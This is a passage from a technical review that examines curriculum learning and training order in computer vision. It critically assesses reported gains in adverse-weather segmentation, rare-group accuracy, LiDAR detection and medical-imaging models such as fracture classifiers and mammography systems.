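The gains are consistent, but one low-scoring run inflates the largest, MIC's increase from 65.9 to 70.0. The reported average and range imply that MIC's three mixed-order runs scored about 63, 67 and 68. Without the lowest run, the gain would shrink from 4.1 points to 2.6.

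The schedule also trains the network more on night scenes. It alternates 1,200 steps on daytime conditions with 4,000 on night until step 12,000, then mixes all conditions. Over 40,000 steps, the network sees roughly 15,400 steps' worth of night images, compared with 10,000 in mixed order. Night is the hardest condition, so the extra training could explain some of the gain. A run with the same share of night images in random order would test this, but Gong and colleagues don't report one.

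They found that using more stages can give worse results. Training in four stages, on rain, fog, snow and then night, gave scores between 65.4 and 67.1, compared with 68.3 for mixed order and 70.3 for two stages followed by mixing. (These are the best scores reached at any point in training, so they are higher than the averages above.) The four-stage runs may have done badly because they lacked the final mixed phase. It may also be that rain is not an intermediate step towards snow in the way that light fog is towards dense fog.

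The full *CoDA* method adds components that treat dark and light images differently, using a threshold to separate them. Gong and colleagues tried ten thresholds on one night benchmark. The method scored 59.2 with the threshold they chose and between 53.9 and 57.1 with the other nine, below plain MIC's 58.6. The headline gain on that benchmark therefore depends on having used the test images to pick the threshold.

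Newer methods also need stages less because they update their pseudo-labels throughout training, whereas the 2019 and 2020 designs kept them fixed within each stage. MIC and similar methods relabel the images using a second copy of the network, a slowly updated average of the first. The labels for night scenes therefore improve as the network does, even when the training images come in mixed order. This probably provides much of the benefit of stages.

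The most recent curriculum for bad weather orders object classes rather than weather conditions. In *Heuristic Self-Paced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) cut objects out of labelled clear scenes and paste them into unlabelled bad-weather scenes. A scheduler, trained by trial and error, ranks the classes to select which ones to paste at each point in training. It receives a reward when the network represents a class similarly in clear and bad weather and differently from the other classes.

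With the HRDA network, the method scored 72.9 on the ACDC test set. The best earlier method in the comparison scored 72.7, and *CoDA* scored 72.6. Wang and colleagues describe their results as evidence that learned schedules can significantly outperform fixed ones, but a lead of 0.2 points doesn't show that. They tested the scheduler by removing parts of it one at a time, but never replaced it with a random ranking of classes. Although the method is partly meant to balance progress across classes, it scored lower than *CoDA* on people in the validation images, at 66.5 compared with 71.3.

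*Ultra* (2026), which trains image restoration and segmentation together so that each improves the other, reached 73.0 with the same network in August 2026. Scores for this network have risen by 0.4 points in over two years.

### Large pretrained backbones

Much larger gains have come from changing the backbone, the part of a network that turns an image into features. The older methods start from backbones trained on ImageNet, while newer ones start from DINOv2 or similar models, which were trained on far larger and more varied collections of images.

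*VFM-UDA++* (Englert and Dubbelman, 2025) adapted a DINOv2 network from Cityscapes to Dark Zurich by ordinary self-training, with no intermediate stage, and scored 68.7, compared with 60.2 for MIC. The two backbones are almost the same size, at 88 and 86 million weights, so size doesn't explain the difference. Better pretraining probably explains most of it, though the methods differ in other ways too.

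*FisherTune* (2025) trains on no fog or night images after pretraining. It adjusts about 5% of the weights of a larger DINOv2 model using only Cityscapes, then applies the model directly to images of bad weather. It also follows a schedule, which gradually increases the number of weights that training may change.

| Method | Fog and night images in training | Foggy Zurich | Dark Zurich | ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
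| Dai and colleagues | Unlabelled, staged | 46.8 | – | – |
| Sakaridis and colleagues | Unlabelled, staged | – | 42.5 | – |
| MIC | Unlabelled, mixed | 53.3 | 60.2 | 70.4 |
| Gong and colleagues | Unlabelled, staged then mixed | 60.9 | 61.2 | 72.6 |
| *Ultra* | Unlabelled | – | – | 73.0 |
| Englert and Dubbelman | Unlabelled, no stages | – | 68.7 | – |
| *FisherTune* | None | 56.9 | 66.6 | 77.5 |

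The 2019 and 2020 scores are now out of date. A network with no special training for darkness beats the best 2020 result from staged training by 24 points.

Smaller differences in the table are less reliable. *FisherTune* doesn't state which part of Dark Zurich it used, although HRDA scores 55.9 on the test images and only 42.1 on the validation images. Papers also report different ACDC scores for Rein, a rival way of adjusting DINOv2. *FisherTune* reports 77.6, while *Mamba as a Bridge* (2025) reports an average of 69.6 over the four conditions. Differences in averaging, test images or resolution may explain the gap. A large backbone trained only on clear scenes could therefore be well ahead of the best adaptation methods on ACDC, or only about level with them.

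Even a tie with the staged methods would make staging unnecessary for most teams that can run such a backbone, since they could skip collecting bad-weather photographs. The pretraining data probably included plenty of fog and darkness, so the benefit may come from more varied data and not from a greater ability to handle unfamiliar conditions. A staged method still leads only in the Foggy Zurich column, but that method, *CoDA*, was trained on unlabelled photographs from the same collection, and the test has only 40 images. No study appears to have compared staged with mixed order on a DINOv2 backbone, so staging might help there too.

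### Night is still the hardest condition

The best network in *Mamba as a Bridge*, trained only on Cityscapes, scored 82.3 in fog, 78.6 in rain and 74.9 in snow, but 57.9 at night. In *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025), a strong pretrained network trained only on clear scenes scored 57.8 on ACDC's night images. Adding synthetic bad-weather images raised this by 2.7 points, averaged over ten runs, while training on real, labelled images of every condition gave 62.1. The synthetic images therefore produced over half the improvement that real labelled images did, without training in stages. Even with real labels, the night score was about 20 points below those for fog and rain.

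*LiDSeg* (2026), a more efficient network trained on labelled ACDC images, scored 54.9 to 56.0 at night. Versions trained on all conditions together outperformed those specialized for one. When labels exist for every condition, mixing the data may work better than the 2019 fog system's method of switching between specialized models.

Small networks have gained much less from this progress. *Semantic Prism* (2026) tested several compact models trained on Cityscapes on ACDC without adaptation. SegFormer-B0, one of the smallest, scored 46.5, and two others scored 48.4 and 49.7. Networks of this size are realistic candidates for road use because a car has limited computing power and must process images quickly. They also have the most to gain from adaptation, so they are better for comparing staged and mixed order than the large backbones that now lead the benchmarks.

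## Tests on rare objects and under-represented groups

Even a large driving dataset may contain only a few wheelchair users, whereas every image in a foggy test set shows the condition being tested. Rare objects are also awkward for curriculum learning, because training on easy examples first delays the difficult ones, which often include rare objects. Several widely used methods instead give difficult examples extra weight.

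### How an average hides a rare class

Suppose a network has to classify 10,000 images of people near a road, of which 9,900 show someone on foot and 100 show someone in a wheelchair. A network that labels every image "on foot" has 99% accuracy but never recognizes a wheelchair user. A second network correctly classifies 99% of the people on foot and 90% of the wheelchair users. Its accuracy is (9,801 + 90)/10,000, or 98.9%, so a team that went by average accuracy would choose the first network. Class-balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight, is 50% for the first network and 94.5% for the second.

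Class-balanced scores don't show how well a detector performs on rare groups within a class. If wheelchair users make up 1% of the people labelled "pedestrian", a detector can miss all of them and still find 99% of pedestrians. The tester has to mark wheelchair users as a separate group to discover the failure.

Average accuracy hides similar failures in real data. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) trained networks on Waterbirds, the set of bird photographs pasted onto land and water backgrounds. Standard training reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 72.6% on waterbirds on land, which make up 1.2% of the training images. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, a network trained to recognize blond hair scored 95.6% on average but 47.2% on blond men.

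The detector with the best average score can be the worst at finding novel objects. *VLM-C4L* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) lists six detectors trained on ordinary Waymo driving images and tested on CODA, a dataset of unusual road scenes. Cascade Swin had the highest average precision on Waymo (44.2%) but the lowest average recall on CODA's novel objects (4.3%). Average recall is the share of objects found, averaged over several standards for how closely a box must fit. Sparse R-CNN had the lowest average precision on Waymo (38.8%) and the highest average recall on novel objects (7.6%). All six did badly on novel objects, which is unsurprising because the Waymo labels cover only vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists.

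### Giving hard examples more weight

Object detectors have an extreme form of the imbalance problem. A detector may check 100,000 candidate boxes in an image, of which only a few contain an object. One remedy is online hard example mining, which calculates the loss for every candidate, trains on those with the highest loss and discards the rest. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, proposed keeping all the candidates but shrinking the loss on easy ones:

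FL(p) = −(1 − p)^γ ln p,

where p is the probability the network gives to the right answer. Setting γ = 0 gives the ordinary loss, and γ = 2 worked best. Here is the effect on 10,000 easy background boxes and 10 hard objects:

| | Ordinary loss | Focal loss, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One background box, p = 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.00105 |
| One object, p = 0.1 | 2.30 | 1.87 |
| All 10,000 background boxes | 1,054 | 10.5 |
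| All 10 objects | 23.0 | 18.7 |

The objects' share of the total loss rises from 2% to 64%.

On COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, focal loss reached an average precision of 34.0%, compared with 31.1% for a loss that only reweighted objects against background. With a larger network, focal loss reached 36.0% and the best version of hard example mining 32.8%, so discarding the easy examples completely seems to be a mistake. But the rare class in this study is "any object" as opposed to background, so the scores don't show whether uncommon kinds of object benefited. Focal loss also keeps nearly the full loss on a mislabelled example, because the network gives the wrong label a low probability. Lin and colleagues point out that focal loss does the reverse of robust losses, which reduce the influence of outliers.

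Liu and colleagues' method, Just Train Twice, uses a separate network to identify difficult images. They train this first network for a limited number of epochs and record which training images it gets wrong. They then train a second network from scratch, repeating those images many times in every epoch.

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues adapted to large networks, needs a group label for every training image. It minimizes

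max over groups g of (1/n_g) × (total loss on the images in group g),

where n_g is the size of the group. On its own this fails in large networks. They can fit every training image, so the loss is close to zero in all groups, and the weakness shows up only on new images. Sagawa and colleagues had to add strong regularization or stop training early to make it work.

Liu and colleagues compared these methods and another that trains on the highest-loss images at each step. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy.

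| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3 / 72.6 | 95.6 / 47.2 |
| Highest current loss | 96.0 / 75.9 | 82.5 / 64.4 |
| Just Train Twice | 93.3 / 86.7 | 88.0 / 81.1 |
| Group DRO | 93.5 / 91.4 | 92.9 / 88.9 |

These gains on the worst group are far larger than the effects of training order in most of the controlled experiments, though average accuracy fell. The gains also depend on someone knowing which groups matter. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings of Just Train Twice by average accuracy, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds dropped from 86.7% to 62.5%. A validation set of only 119 images with group labels was enough to avoid this drop, but a team can label only the groups it has thought of.

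Two further tests suggest that the method works by changing the proportions of the groups, not by finding individually difficult images. Replacing each repeated image with a random one from the same group hardly changed the result (86%). Updating the list of mistakes every 10 or 20 epochs, so that it followed the network's current errors, reduced worst-group accuracy to 77.1% and 72.1%, respectively.

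These methods give hard examples more weight but don't schedule them before the easy ones, so they aren't strictly anti-curricula. A team could combine the two approaches by using easy-first order early in training and giving hard examples extra weight later.

### How easy-first order could entrench a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the label describes. Most waterbirds in the Waterbirds dataset are pictured on water, so a network can classify most of the images from the background alone. The first network in Just Train Twice evidently did this, since it misclassified 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. Those 49 made up 19% of its mistakes, which implies about 260 mistakes among the 4,795 training images.

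A curriculum that ranked images by this network's loss would put all 260 at the end. If it used a linear schedule that starts with 20% of the data and reaches 100% halfway through training, the first of the 260 would enter after about 47% of the training steps. Until then, the network would train on images in which the background almost always predicts the right label, and it could reach a low loss without using the bird's shape. Balancing the classes at each stage wouldn't help, because waterbirds on water would fill the waterbird quota. Similarly, a driving network that trained first on people on pavements and crossings might depend on those surroundings and miss someone lying on a motorway.

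This is an inference, because Liu and colleagues didn't test a curriculum. Rubruck and colleagues' experiment with cartoon bugs provides some evidence against it, since networks that learned the rule first did better on its exceptions. But exceptions made up half of the final block in that experiment, whereas waterbirds on land would make up only their natural 1.2% of images by the end of an ordinary easy-first schedule. An early shortcut may be reversible if exceptions are common enough later. A direct test would train networks on Waterbirds in easy-first, hard-first and random order, with equal exposure to every image, and compare worst-group accuracy.

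### From natural proportions to balanced ones

Some curricula for unbalanced data do increase the share of rare examples over time. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Curriculum Learning for Imbalanced Data Classification*, used CelebA with all 40 of its yes-or-no attributes, such as "bald" and "blurry". Their schedule sets the target ratio of common to rare examples in each batch to

(ratio in the training data)^g,

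where g falls from 1 to 0. If 100 faces lack an attribute for every one that has it, the target starts at 100:1, passes 10:1 when g is 0.5, and ends at 1:1. With the cosine schedule that worked best, g doesn't reach 0.5 until two-thirds of the way through training. The program meets the target by dropping some common examples and giving the rare ones more weight.

A second schedule changes the loss. Early in training, the network mainly learns to produce similar internal features for images with the same label and different features for the rest, and this goal then fades in favour of plain classification. Class-balanced accuracy on CelebA rose with each addition:

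| Training | Class-balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard | 81.17% |
| Selective Learning (fixed target ratio) | 85.93% |
| Sampling schedule | 86.58% |
| Sampling schedule, with feature loss | 87.55% |
| Sampling schedule, with fading feature loss | 89.05% |

Selective Learning, an earlier method that rebalances with a fixed target, helps isolate the effect of the curriculum. It gained 4.8 points over standard training, and changing the target gradually added only another 0.65. Wang and colleagues tried five shapes of sampling schedule, which scored between 85.11% and 86.58%, and two of them did worse than the fixed target. Phasing out the feature loss added more, at 1.5 points, but this changes the training objective over time rather than the selection of examples.

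The largest gains came on RAP, a set of 41,585 pedestrian images from indoor cameras. Class-balanced accuracy rose from 68.0% to 85.5% for attributes where common examples outnumbered rare ones by more than 50 to 1, and from 79.3% to 83.1% for attributes with ratios up to 25 to 1. The baseline did no rebalancing, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the schedule.

Researchers disagree about which direction such a schedule should take. *A Comprehensive Survey on Imbalanced Data Learning* (2025) describes two curricula: Dynamic Curriculum Learning, which ends with rare examples over-represented, and CASED, a method for finding lung nodules in CT scans. CASED starts with nodules and their immediate surroundings, then moves towards the natural proportions, in which nodules are extremely rare.

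### Harder augmentation for well-learned classes

*CUDA* (Ahn, Ko and Yun, 2023) schedules augmentation strength separately for each class. At strength 3, it applies three random alterations, such as rotation or blur, each at magnitude 3. After every epoch, it tests the network on altered training images from each class. If the network gets enough of them right at every strength up to the current one (60% in the CIFAR-100 runs), the method raises the strength for that class by one. Otherwise, it lowers it by one.

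CUDA helps rare classes mainly by making the common ones harder. When Ahn and colleagues strongly augmented only the more common half of the classes, accuracy on the rarest classes rose from 8.2% to 12.8%, but it fell to 2.3% when they augmented only the less common half. They found that strongly augmenting a class reduces its weights in the network's final layer, so the network predicts that class less often. In a full CUDA run with the ordinary loss, the ten most common classes reached an average augmentation strength of 3.7, while the ten rarest stayed close to zero and so had almost no curriculum.

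The tests used versions of CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with as few as five images in the smallest class. The figures below are accuracies on classes with fewer than 20 training images, without CUDA and then with it.

| Base method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Standard loss | 8.2% → 9.4% | 5.8% → 13.5% |
| Extra weight for rare classes late in training | 16.1% → 26.7% | 29.0% → 30.3% |
| Loss corrected for class frequency | 23.0% → 28.7% | 31.8% → 32.3% |
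| Balanced contrastive learning | 32.9% → 33.9% | 36.3% → 36.6% |

CUDA helped in every row, but on ImageNet it added at most 1.3 points to the methods that already accounted for imbalance. The choice of base method mattered far more. The method in the second row is itself a simple schedule. Without CUDA, it did worse on both datasets than the frequency-corrected loss in the third row, which needs no schedule.

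As one control on CIFAR-100, Ahn and colleagues applied five random alterations to images throughout training. This raised rare-class accuracy to 25.6% with the late-weighting method, nearly matching CUDA's 26.7%, but brought no gain on rare classes with the frequency-corrected loss. Extra augmentation alone therefore doesn't always explain CUDA's benefit.

In a test meant to isolate the curriculum, a network retrained from scratch with CUDA's final augmentation strengths from the first epoch did worse than one trained with rising strengths. But the retrained network's augmentation was stronger on average, so the difference could come from the amount of augmentation rather than its order. Shuffling the rising strengths over time would have tested the order directly.

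### Pasting harder objects into laser scans

Developers of laser-scan detectors often paste labelled cars and pedestrians from other scans into each training scan, normally at random. Zhu, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Curricular Object Manipulation in LiDAR-based Object Detection*, paste easy objects first and harder ones later. They sort pedestrians into 15 groups by distance and by how much of the body the laser points cover, and vehicles into 135 groups by those measures plus size and angle. They rate each group's difficulty by the detector's recent confidence on it.

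A second component gives each object's loss the weight

w = 1 + h × (1 − e^(−5s))/(1 + e^(−5s)),

where s is the detector's confidence in the object minus its running average, and h falls to zero by the end of training. With h = 1 at the start, an object 0.2 below average has a weight of 0.54 and one 0.2 above has a weight of 1.46. These detectors already use focal loss or something like it, which pushes the other way. The curriculum generally worked best when h reached zero near the end of training, so in effect it holds back the emphasis on hard objects and then releases it.

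The detectors trained on a fifth of the Waymo Open Dataset. Average precision for pedestrians was:

| Detector | No pasting | Random pasting | Full curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 62.4% | 65.4% | 66.7% |
| PointPillars | 64.4% | 65.5% | 66.8% |
| CenterPoint | 72.8% | 73.6% | 75.4% |

Random pasting is a good baseline because it draws on the same collection of objects as the curriculum. The curriculum beat it by 1.3 to 1.8 points on pedestrians and 0.9 to 1.4 on vehicles. The gains that Zhu and colleagues highlight, such as 4.3 points for SECOND, are larger because they are measured against training without pasting.

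The study also compares all three orders on the same data. For vehicles with CenterPoint, easy-first pasting raised average precision from 71.05% to 72.03%, while hard-first pasting did worse than random pasting, by 0.27 points in one setting. However, the schedules changed which objects the program pasted, as well as their order. By the paper's formula, the easy-first schedule gets only halfway down the difficulty ranking by the end of training. In the hard-first run with the 0.27-point loss, the schedule covers only the hardest tenth, which is close to pasting hard objects throughout. The results could therefore mean that moderately easy objects are the most useful to paste at any point in training. Zhu and colleagues fixed the random seed and report no repeat runs.

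The difficult objects here are mostly distant ones with sparse laser points, and these are not necessarily rare. Pedestrians and vehicles are common classes, and there are no separate results for unusual kinds of either.

### A detector that learns from rewards

Jia's 2025 detector is a general-purpose model for images and text, trained by reinforcement learning with a method called group relative policy optimization. The model proposes several boxes for an object, and each box earns a reward, r, that depends on its overlap with the true box. The program then calculates each box's advantage,

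(r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group),

and makes boxes with positive advantages more likely. If four boxes earn 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, their advantages are about 1.3, 0.4, −0.4 and −1.3.

Easy-first order has a clearer purpose in reward-based training than in ordinary training, where the loss always compares the output with the right answer. If every box the model tries misses a half-hidden cyclist, all the rewards are equal and the model can't learn from that image which box was better. Starting with images where some attempts succeed could therefore prevent a lot of wasted training.

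Jia first trained the model to find objects from written descriptions, then trained it on CODA and the driving dataset BDD-100K. An ablation compared four ways of using the driving data, scored at a required overlap of 0.5:

| Training | CODA | BDD-100K |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to hard | 58.9 | 63.4 |
| Random mixture | 57.8 | 61.2 |
| No curriculum enhancement | 56.8 | 60.5 |
| Hard images only | 53.8 | 57.0 |

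The closest test of the effect of order is the comparison between the first two rows, which differ by 1.1 and 2.2 points. From Jia's description, the second and third rows both seem to use all the data from the start without ranking it, yet they differ by 1.0 and 0.7 points. If they are the same kind of run, chance could explain most of the gain on CODA. The curriculum also raised the share of CODA images from 60% to 80% during training, and Jia doesn't say whether the random mixture had the same overall share.

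The result also depends heavily on tuning. Jia tried four stage lengths for the curriculum, and only one beat the random mixture on CODA. The shortest stages scored 52.0 and the longest 53.2, both well below the mixture's score.

The larger gains in the introduction, 7.1% and 9.4%, are measured against ordinary supervised training, so they combine the effects of reinforcement learning and the curriculum. The text also reports an 8.4-point gain over random mixing for pedestrians and non-motorized vehicles on CODA, but no table gives results by class. No run trained on the hard examples first.

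### VLM-C4L: selecting corner cases and replaying ordinary scenes

Hu and colleagues chose glare and fog as their corner cases because US crash reports had linked both to failures of driver-assistance systems. They used CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text description, to select 1,202 glare images and 2,509 fog images from the CODA dataset. They split these into training, validation and test sets so that each had a similar mix of clear and borderline examples.

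They then fine-tuned detectors already trained on Waymo, mixing the new images with about 10,000 replayed Waymo images so that the detectors wouldn't forget ordinary driving. After each round, the program selected some of the new images for later replay. It altered each image several times and kept the image if the detector's predictions for the copies differed too much. For example, if the most common prediction appeared for only five of ten copies, the uncertainty was 0.5, above the threshold of 0.4, and the program kept the image.

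Average precision for Sparse R-CNN improved greatly, and an ablation shows where the gain came from:

| Fine-tuning | Glare | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6% | 16.7% |
| Random split | 20.4% | 22.4% |
| Split guided by CLIP | 23.9% | 23.8% |
| Random split, with augmentation | 29.7% | 27.3% |
| Split guided by CLIP, with augmentation | 32.5% | 30.7% |

Training on images with glare raised the score on glare by about six points, augmentation added another nine, and the guided split added around three. The gain from the guided split is uncertain because the split also determines the test images, so the versions with and without it may have been tested on different images. A split that makes the training and test sets more alike could raise the score without improving the detector.

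The score on ordinary Waymo scenes fell by 1.7 points. The amount of replay controls the trade-off between performance on these scenes and on glare. In runs without augmentation, replaying 20,000 images instead of 10,000 raised the Waymo score by about half a point but lowered the glare score from 23.9% to 19.1%.

Hu and colleagues call the method curriculum-based at one point, but they describe no easy-to-hard schedule and never vary the order of the images. The results cover conditions such as glare and fog, not rare classes. The study doesn't report whether fine-tuning improved recall on CODA's novel objects, which was 7.6% for Sparse R-CNN before fine-tuning.

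## Medical imaging studies

Medical images allow two kinds of test that driving scenes rarely do. Doctors can rank cases by difficulty, so researchers don't have to rank them with a network or by the size of a labelled box. Researchers can also test a finished model at a hospital that supplied none of its training data. This is called external validation, and it exposes the model to a real distribution shift. *Radiomics in Medical Imaging* (2026) notes that performance often falls in these tests.

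*A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that only 40 of 213 studies used external validation. Most of the 40 tested on another public benchmark, sometimes just a different edition of the original one, and very few used data from several independent hospitals.

### Difficulty according to doctors

Surgeons choose an operation for a broken hip partly by the type of fracture, and they often disagree about the type. Experienced trauma surgeons agree with each other about 71% of the time, and residents 66%. Jiménez-Sánchez, Mateus and colleagues (2020), in *Medical-based Deep Curriculum Learning for Improved Fracture Classification*, trained a network to sort X-rays from one Munich hospital into six types of fracture and a "no fracture" class. They took difficulty from doctors in two ways. An experienced radiologist ranked the seven classes,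 and a committee of experts read the images twice, which gave a measure of consistency called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two readings match 80% of the time and chance alone would produce 50%, κ is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6.

The last column below shows each class's F1 score under standard training. F1 combines the share of a class's images that the network correctly identifies with the share of its predictions for that class that are correct.

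| Class | Images | Radiologist's rank (1 = easiest) | κ | F1, standard training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fracture | 567 | 1 | 0.92 | 84.8 |
| A1 | 114 | 2 | 0.69 | 29.5 |
| B1 | 79 | 3 | 0.60 | 52.8 |
| B2 | 241 | 4 | 0.56 | 29.2 |
| A2 | 197 | 5 | 0.56 | 61.4 |
| B3 | 133 | 6 | 0.38 | 48.7 |
| A3 | 16 | 7 | 0.62 | 25.2 |

The two expert measures differ on A3, which the radiologist ranked hardest but which has the third-highest κ. Neither measure matches the network's performance. A1 was the easiest fracture by both measures, but the network did far worse on it than on A2 or B3. Both measures also assign difficulty by class, not by image, so a textbook example of B3 counts as harder than a blurred, ambiguous A1.

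### Easy-first order on the fracture X-rays

At the start of each epoch, the program shuffles the images with a bias, so that those from easier classes tend to come up earlier. In a follow-up, *Curriculum learning for improved femur fracture classification* (2020), the same researchers compared this reordering with two other methods. One trains on a subset that starts at 25% of the data and grows to all of it over ten epochs. The other gives images from easier classes more weight in the loss. The average F1 scores over ten runs, using κ as the measure of difficulty, were:

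| Method | Easy-first | Random | Hard-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering within each epoch | 68.9 | 56.6 | 34.6 |
| Growing subsets | 66.5 | 58.9 | 50.9 |
| Loss weights | 64.7 | 58.3 | 55.2 |

This is the best evidence in medical imaging that order matters. In the first row, every image appears once per epoch whatever the order, and the random figure is standard training. The second row includes a random curriculum, and easy-first order beat it by 7.6 points. (Both papers describe the overall gain as about 15%. The figures in the first row give 12 points, or 22% in relative terms.)

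The effect is much larger than in most of the controlled experiments on everyday photographs. One possible reason is that the training set had fewer than 1,000 original X-rays, and curricula seem to help most when a network is well short of what it could achieve. Another is that labels in the low-κ classes are probably less reliable, because doctors are inconsistent on them, and easy-first order also did well with unreliable labels in other experiments. Hard-first reordering may have scored very low because each epoch then ends with a run of easy classes, and the network may partly forget the others just before its test.

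Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues' third measure of difficulty was the entropy of the network's predictions, which is high when the predictions are uncertain. They ran the network several times on each image with random parts switched off, averaged the probabilities, and calculated the entropy of the average. They put the images with the highest entropy first, reasoning that the network had most to learn from them. This is closer to hard-first order, but it also beat standard training, with an F1 of 65.5 using growing subsets. The radiologist's ranking and κ gave nearly equal results (67.6 and 68.9), although they put A3 at opposite ends of the fracture types. The ranking clearly affected the result, but it's doubtful that rankings worked well because they put easy images before hard ones.

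The follow-up isn't an independent replication, because its main scores for standard training and for reordering by κ are identical to those in the first paper. All the images came from one hospital, and the test set had roughly 270. The claim that the network matches experienced surgeons rests on comparing its F1 score with published figures for surgeons who didn't read these test images.

### Few labels and wrong labels

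The curriculum based on κ scored 63.5 with only 60% of the training X-rays, while standard training scored 56.6 with all of them. Needing fewer labeled images would save considerable money for a hospital that has to pay specialists to label them. The curriculum's results also varied less between runs when it used all the data, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, compared with 4.2 for standard training.

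The more detailed tests used handwritten digits, not X-rays. With 30% of the digits, standard training had an error rate of 9.2%. A random curriculum reduced this to 5.6%, and ranking the digits by class difficulty reduced it further to 4.3%, so most of the gain came from starting with a small set and adding to it. With all the digits, the random curriculum was slightly worse than standard training (2.0% against 1.7%), while the ranked curriculum had an error rate of 1.2%.

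In another test, the researchers changed 30% of the labels to the next digit up. The error rate was 9.5% with standard training, 8.8% with reordering by class difficulty, and 5.4% with weighting each image by the network's uncertainty. Ranking whole classes can't single out individual wrong labels, which explains some of the difference. But the weighting changes how much each image counts throughout training, so the best result with wrong labels doesn't depend on showing certain images first.

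### Patches before whole mammograms

A mammogram may measure 5,500 by 3,000 pixels, and a typical cluster of calcium deposits covers about 0.5% of it. Shrinking the image to the size most networks use can erase such details. In *A Multi-Scale CNN and Curriculum Learning Strategy for Mammogram Classification*, Lotter, Sorensen and Cox (2017) first trained networks on patches of 256 by 256 pixels. The networks learned to detect whether a patch contained an abnormality, then whether it was malignant. The researchers then combined these networks into a model that scans the whole image and trained it on a single label, cancer or no cancer.

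They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a random cancer case a higher score than a random healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5. On a public collection of scanned film mammograms, the staged model reached 0.89, and the same model without the patch stage reached 0.65. (Randomly resizing the training images raised the staged result to 0.92.)

The gap is very large, but training order may not explain all of it, because the patch stage also used outlines that radiologists had drawn around each abnormality. The model that skipped this stage lacked that information and started from random weights. Starting from ImageNet weights raised a different network's score from 0.59 to 0.77, so good initial weights can help a lot even when they come from images unrelated to breast imaging. A fair control would use the same outlines but mix patches and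 whole images from the first training step.

### Five radiologists and an unfamiliar hospital

Lotter, Diab and colleagues (2021) scaled up the method in *Robust breast cancer detection in mammography and digital breast tomosynthesis*. They trained a network on two million patches, used it to initialize a detector that draws boxes on whole mammograms, and then trained the detector on images labelled only as cancer or no cancer. A version for 3D mammography first collapses the most suspicious regions of the scan into one flat image.

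The researchers compared the system with doctors using mammograms from a Massachusetts health system that had supplied no training data. Five specialist radiologists read 131 mammograms from women who received a cancer diagnosis within three months, and 154 from women whose next screening was also clear. On average, the radiologists caught 82.0% of the cancers and correctly cleared 66.9% of the healthy women. The system caught 96.2% of the cancers when its threshold was set to clear the same share of healthy women.

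The researchers also tested the system and the radiologists on 120 mammograms taken from the same cancer patients one to two years earlier and read as normal at the time. The system flagged 73.3% of these, and the radiologists flagged 55.8%. Some of the cancers may not have been visible yet, so the highest achievable score is unknown.

The study compared the system with good radiologists on hard cases, which is a far more meaningful test than accuracy on small photographs. The setting was still artificial, because the radiologists had no patient histories and knew that the set contained more cancers than usual. That knowledge may be why they recalled a third of the healthy women. Several of the researchers, including Lotter, worked for the company that develops the system.

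The system also did well elsewhere:

| Test images | Scanner maker | Did the site supply training data? | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | Hologic | No | 0.945 |
| China | Hologic | No | 0.971 |
| United Kingdom | Hologic | Yes, from other patients | 0.963 |
| Oregon | GE | Yes, from other patients | 0.927 |
| Oregon, 3D | Hologic | 2D images only | 0.947 |

The Chinese patients already had symptoms, and their tumours were larger than those screening usually finds. When the researchers adjusted for tumour size, the AUC was 0.956. Results at the two entirely new sites were therefore about as good as at the familiar ones, which is strong evidence that the finished system still performs well when the hospital changes.

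Lotter and colleagues suggest that their mammography system may generalize well because its training data came from five sources, so its performance isn't evidence that the staged training is responsible. In an earlier version of the paper, Lotter, Diab and colleagues (2019) ran three rival models on the Massachusetts images, and the best of these had an AUC of 0.895. But the rivals also differed from their system in training data and design. The closest thing to an ablation is a comparison of the 3D version before and after its last training stage, when its AUC rose from 0.865 to 0.947. That stage also introduced 3D scans that the earlier model had never trained on. None of these mammography experiments separates the effect of training order from that of the extra annotation or data.

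### A patch curriculum at an outside hospital

Four years later, Camurdan, Tanyel and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-efficient, patch-based, explainable deep learning using curriculum method for breast cancer detection*, varied the amount of annotation. Their network trained on patches of 128, 256 and then 512 pixels, followed by whole mammograms. The development images came from 1,976 women at three private university hospitals with GE and Hologic scanners. The external test used 4,276 mammograms from a state hospital with a Siemens scanner. Half the women in each set had cancer. The average F1 scores over ten runs were:

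| Images with boxes around the cancers | Original hospitals | Outside hospital |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline, whole images only) | 80.6 | 74.7 |
| 20% | 82.4 | 77.8 |
| 40% | 83.0 | 78.2 |
| 100% | 84.0 | 78.7 |

The first 20% of the boxes produced three-quarters of the gain at the outside hospital, which matters when radiologists' time is scarce. The baseline's score fell by 5.9 points at that hospital, and the full-curriculum network's fell by 5.2. The curriculum network did better at both hospitals but was only slightly less sensitive to the change.

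The baseline used no boxes or patches and apparently trained only for the final 15 epochs, while the curriculum networks first trained on patches for 300 epochs. Camurdan and colleagues attribute the improvement to the gradual increase in complexity, but they report no run that mixed the patch sizes or ordered them from large to small.

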